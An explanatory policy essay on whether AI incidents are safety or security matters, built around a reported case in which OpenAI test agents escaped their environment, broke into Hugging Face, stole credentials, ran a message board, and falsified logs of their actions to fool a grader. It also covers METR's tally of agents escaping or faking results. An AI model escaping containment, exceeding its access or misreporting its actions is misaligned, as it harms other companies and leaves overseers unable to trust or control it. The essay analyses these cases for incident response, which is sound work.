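Lin and colleagues separate the fields by intent. They would classify OpenAI's part in the incident as a safety failure, because they count "misaligned objectives" among the causes of such failures. Their examples of adversaries are all human (hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders).

This correctly directs OpenAI to start with the behaviour of its own models, but it is less helpful to Hugging Face. On a strict reading, there had been no security incident because nobody intended one, even though an intruder had broken in and taken credentials. Hugging Face also had to choose its defences before it knew whether the intruder was a criminal's agent or one that had escaped from a test.

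Intent no longer separates safety from security when an AI system can adapt to a defence. A checksum, for example, catches noise on a line but not forgery. Suppose that an AI agent alters a message because the altered version will earn it a higher score. No person wants to deceive the recipient, but the agent can recalculate the checksum as easily as a forger can. So the sender needs a code with a secret key, just as they would against a forger.

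Similarly, after some agents had trouble with impersonation on their message board, they developed a way to sign their messages cryptographically. They were using a standard security tool against other AI agents, regardless of what anyone at OpenAI had intended.

We could therefore draw the line by asking whether the source of the harm can adapt to a defence. Under this rule, the attack on Hugging Face is a security problem and a storm is still a safety problem. But the rule would move much of alignment research into security. The cleaning robot that disables its own vision has found a way around its designers' scoring system, and it might find another if they fixed the first. Some researchers may accept this result, but Lin and colleagues want clear boundaries between the fields and count misaligned goals as a safety problem.

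### One framework for both fields

Cisco, which sells networking equipment and security products, wants companies to manage safety and security risks together. Chang, Saade and colleagues argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) that real attackers combine the two. For example, an attacker might use one manipulated prompt both to get past a chatbot's content filter and to steal its training data.

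They still define the terms separately. AI safety means helping to ensure that systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". AI security means protecting systems from unauthorised use and attacks, and ensuring "accountability", so that people can check and control what an AI system does on their behalf.

Accountability can fail without malice, which makes it useful for the Hugging Face case. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications they noticed were small experiments, apparently meant to fool the automated grader rather than people. But a company that can't trust its records can't be sure what its agents have done. Under Cisco's definition, that is a security problem whatever the agents' purpose.

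The rest of the framework fits less well. Chang and colleagues sort technical threats into 19 attacker goals, with 40 techniques under them. Investigators could probably match much of what the agents did to the techniques, since the framework covers agents that communicate and share memory. To assign a goal, they would first have to treat the agents as attackers and then decide whether passing a test counts as a goal of an attack. The safety part lists 25 categories of harmful content that a model might produce, such as toxic text, so it doesn't cover break-ins.

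A shared list can still keep a company from running separate risk reviews that miss the same problem. But Cisco has a commercial reason to recommend one, because customers who see every AI risk as part of a single security programme may buy more from a security company. Chang and colleagues chose seven areas in which to compare their framework with four other sources of guidance. They gave their own framework full marks in all seven and gave no other source full marks in more than one.

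### When publishing a flaw helps an attacker

Whether an incident counts as a safety or a security matter has practical consequences when a company has to report it. The OECD is developing a common format for such reports. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an OECD article that gives its writers' views and not the organisation's, argues that the format works for accidents but lacks information that security specialists need, such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw.

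AI incidents can be accidental or intentional. In Britain, a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated driver. Nobody had tried to trick the camera. In China, by contrast, criminals allegedly used face-swapping software to get past facial recognition and commit fraud.

Publishing every detail of the Chinese case could help other criminals. Security specialists therefore consider how many attackers already know about a flaw. If only a few do, specialists usually keep the details secret until the maker has fixed the product. A public warning does little harm and helps defenders when many attackers already know.

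Intent is a poor guide to this decision. A harmless accident can reveal a flaw that is useful to an attacker. For example, someone who read about the camera's mistake could print another person's number plate on a shirt and walk past on purpose. A deliberate attack, on the other hand, may rely on a flaw that everybody already knows about.

OpenAI's agents had found previously unknown flaws in software from Hugging Face and JFrog. Criminals could use these flaws whether or not the agents had meant any harm. OpenAI told JFrog privately about one of the flaws on 6 July and did not publish a full technical account until 26 August.

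Other lessons were much less risky to share. OpenAI learned that agents given impossible tasks need a safe way to give up, and that agents may follow instructions from strangers on a message board. Other AI companies could use this advice immediately, and it would do little to help someone break into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept everything secret until the software was fixed, its competitors might have gone on running tests with the same weaknesses.

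### One reporting system or two

The best reason for a single system is that people often don't know what kind of incident they are dealing with. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in, which helped the companies see that they were investigating the same event.

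OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the affected software, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had set up a new board by the next day.

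A shared record might have helped somebody connect these events. OpenAI now sends urgent alerts to researchers and security engineers together. If they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI calls the procedure its "AI Safety Incident Response Plan", although much of it concerns intrusions. But a shared record isn't enough by itself, since the staff who investigated in June had already linked the alert to the agents and still let the test continue.

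Separate systems make it easier to keep dangerous details secret because fewer people see them. Qi and colleagues note that, because of the same concern about secrecy, the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety technology than nuclear security technology with other countries.

A single form can also fail to suit anyone. If security specialists insist on detailed evidence about attackers, someone denied a loan by a biased system may face pages of irrelevant questions. Without those questions, though, a software maker may not learn enough to fix a flaw before criminals find it.

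According to the article on the OECD's site, organisations could either add security questions to the common form, to be answered only when relevant, or run separate systems with a clear way to pass cases between them. Either would work for the Hugging Face incident if the public part of the report covered what happened and whom it harmed, and only the affected companies and software makers could see the technical details. Whoever received the report would have to ask whether somebody could repeat the incident on purpose, even if it began as an accident.

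Reports of this kind may become common. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. An agent that fakes a result usually reveals nothing a criminal could reuse, so its developer could publish the case in full. But an agent that escapes may have found a flaw in software that thousands of other companies use, so the developer should withhold the details until those companies can install a fix.
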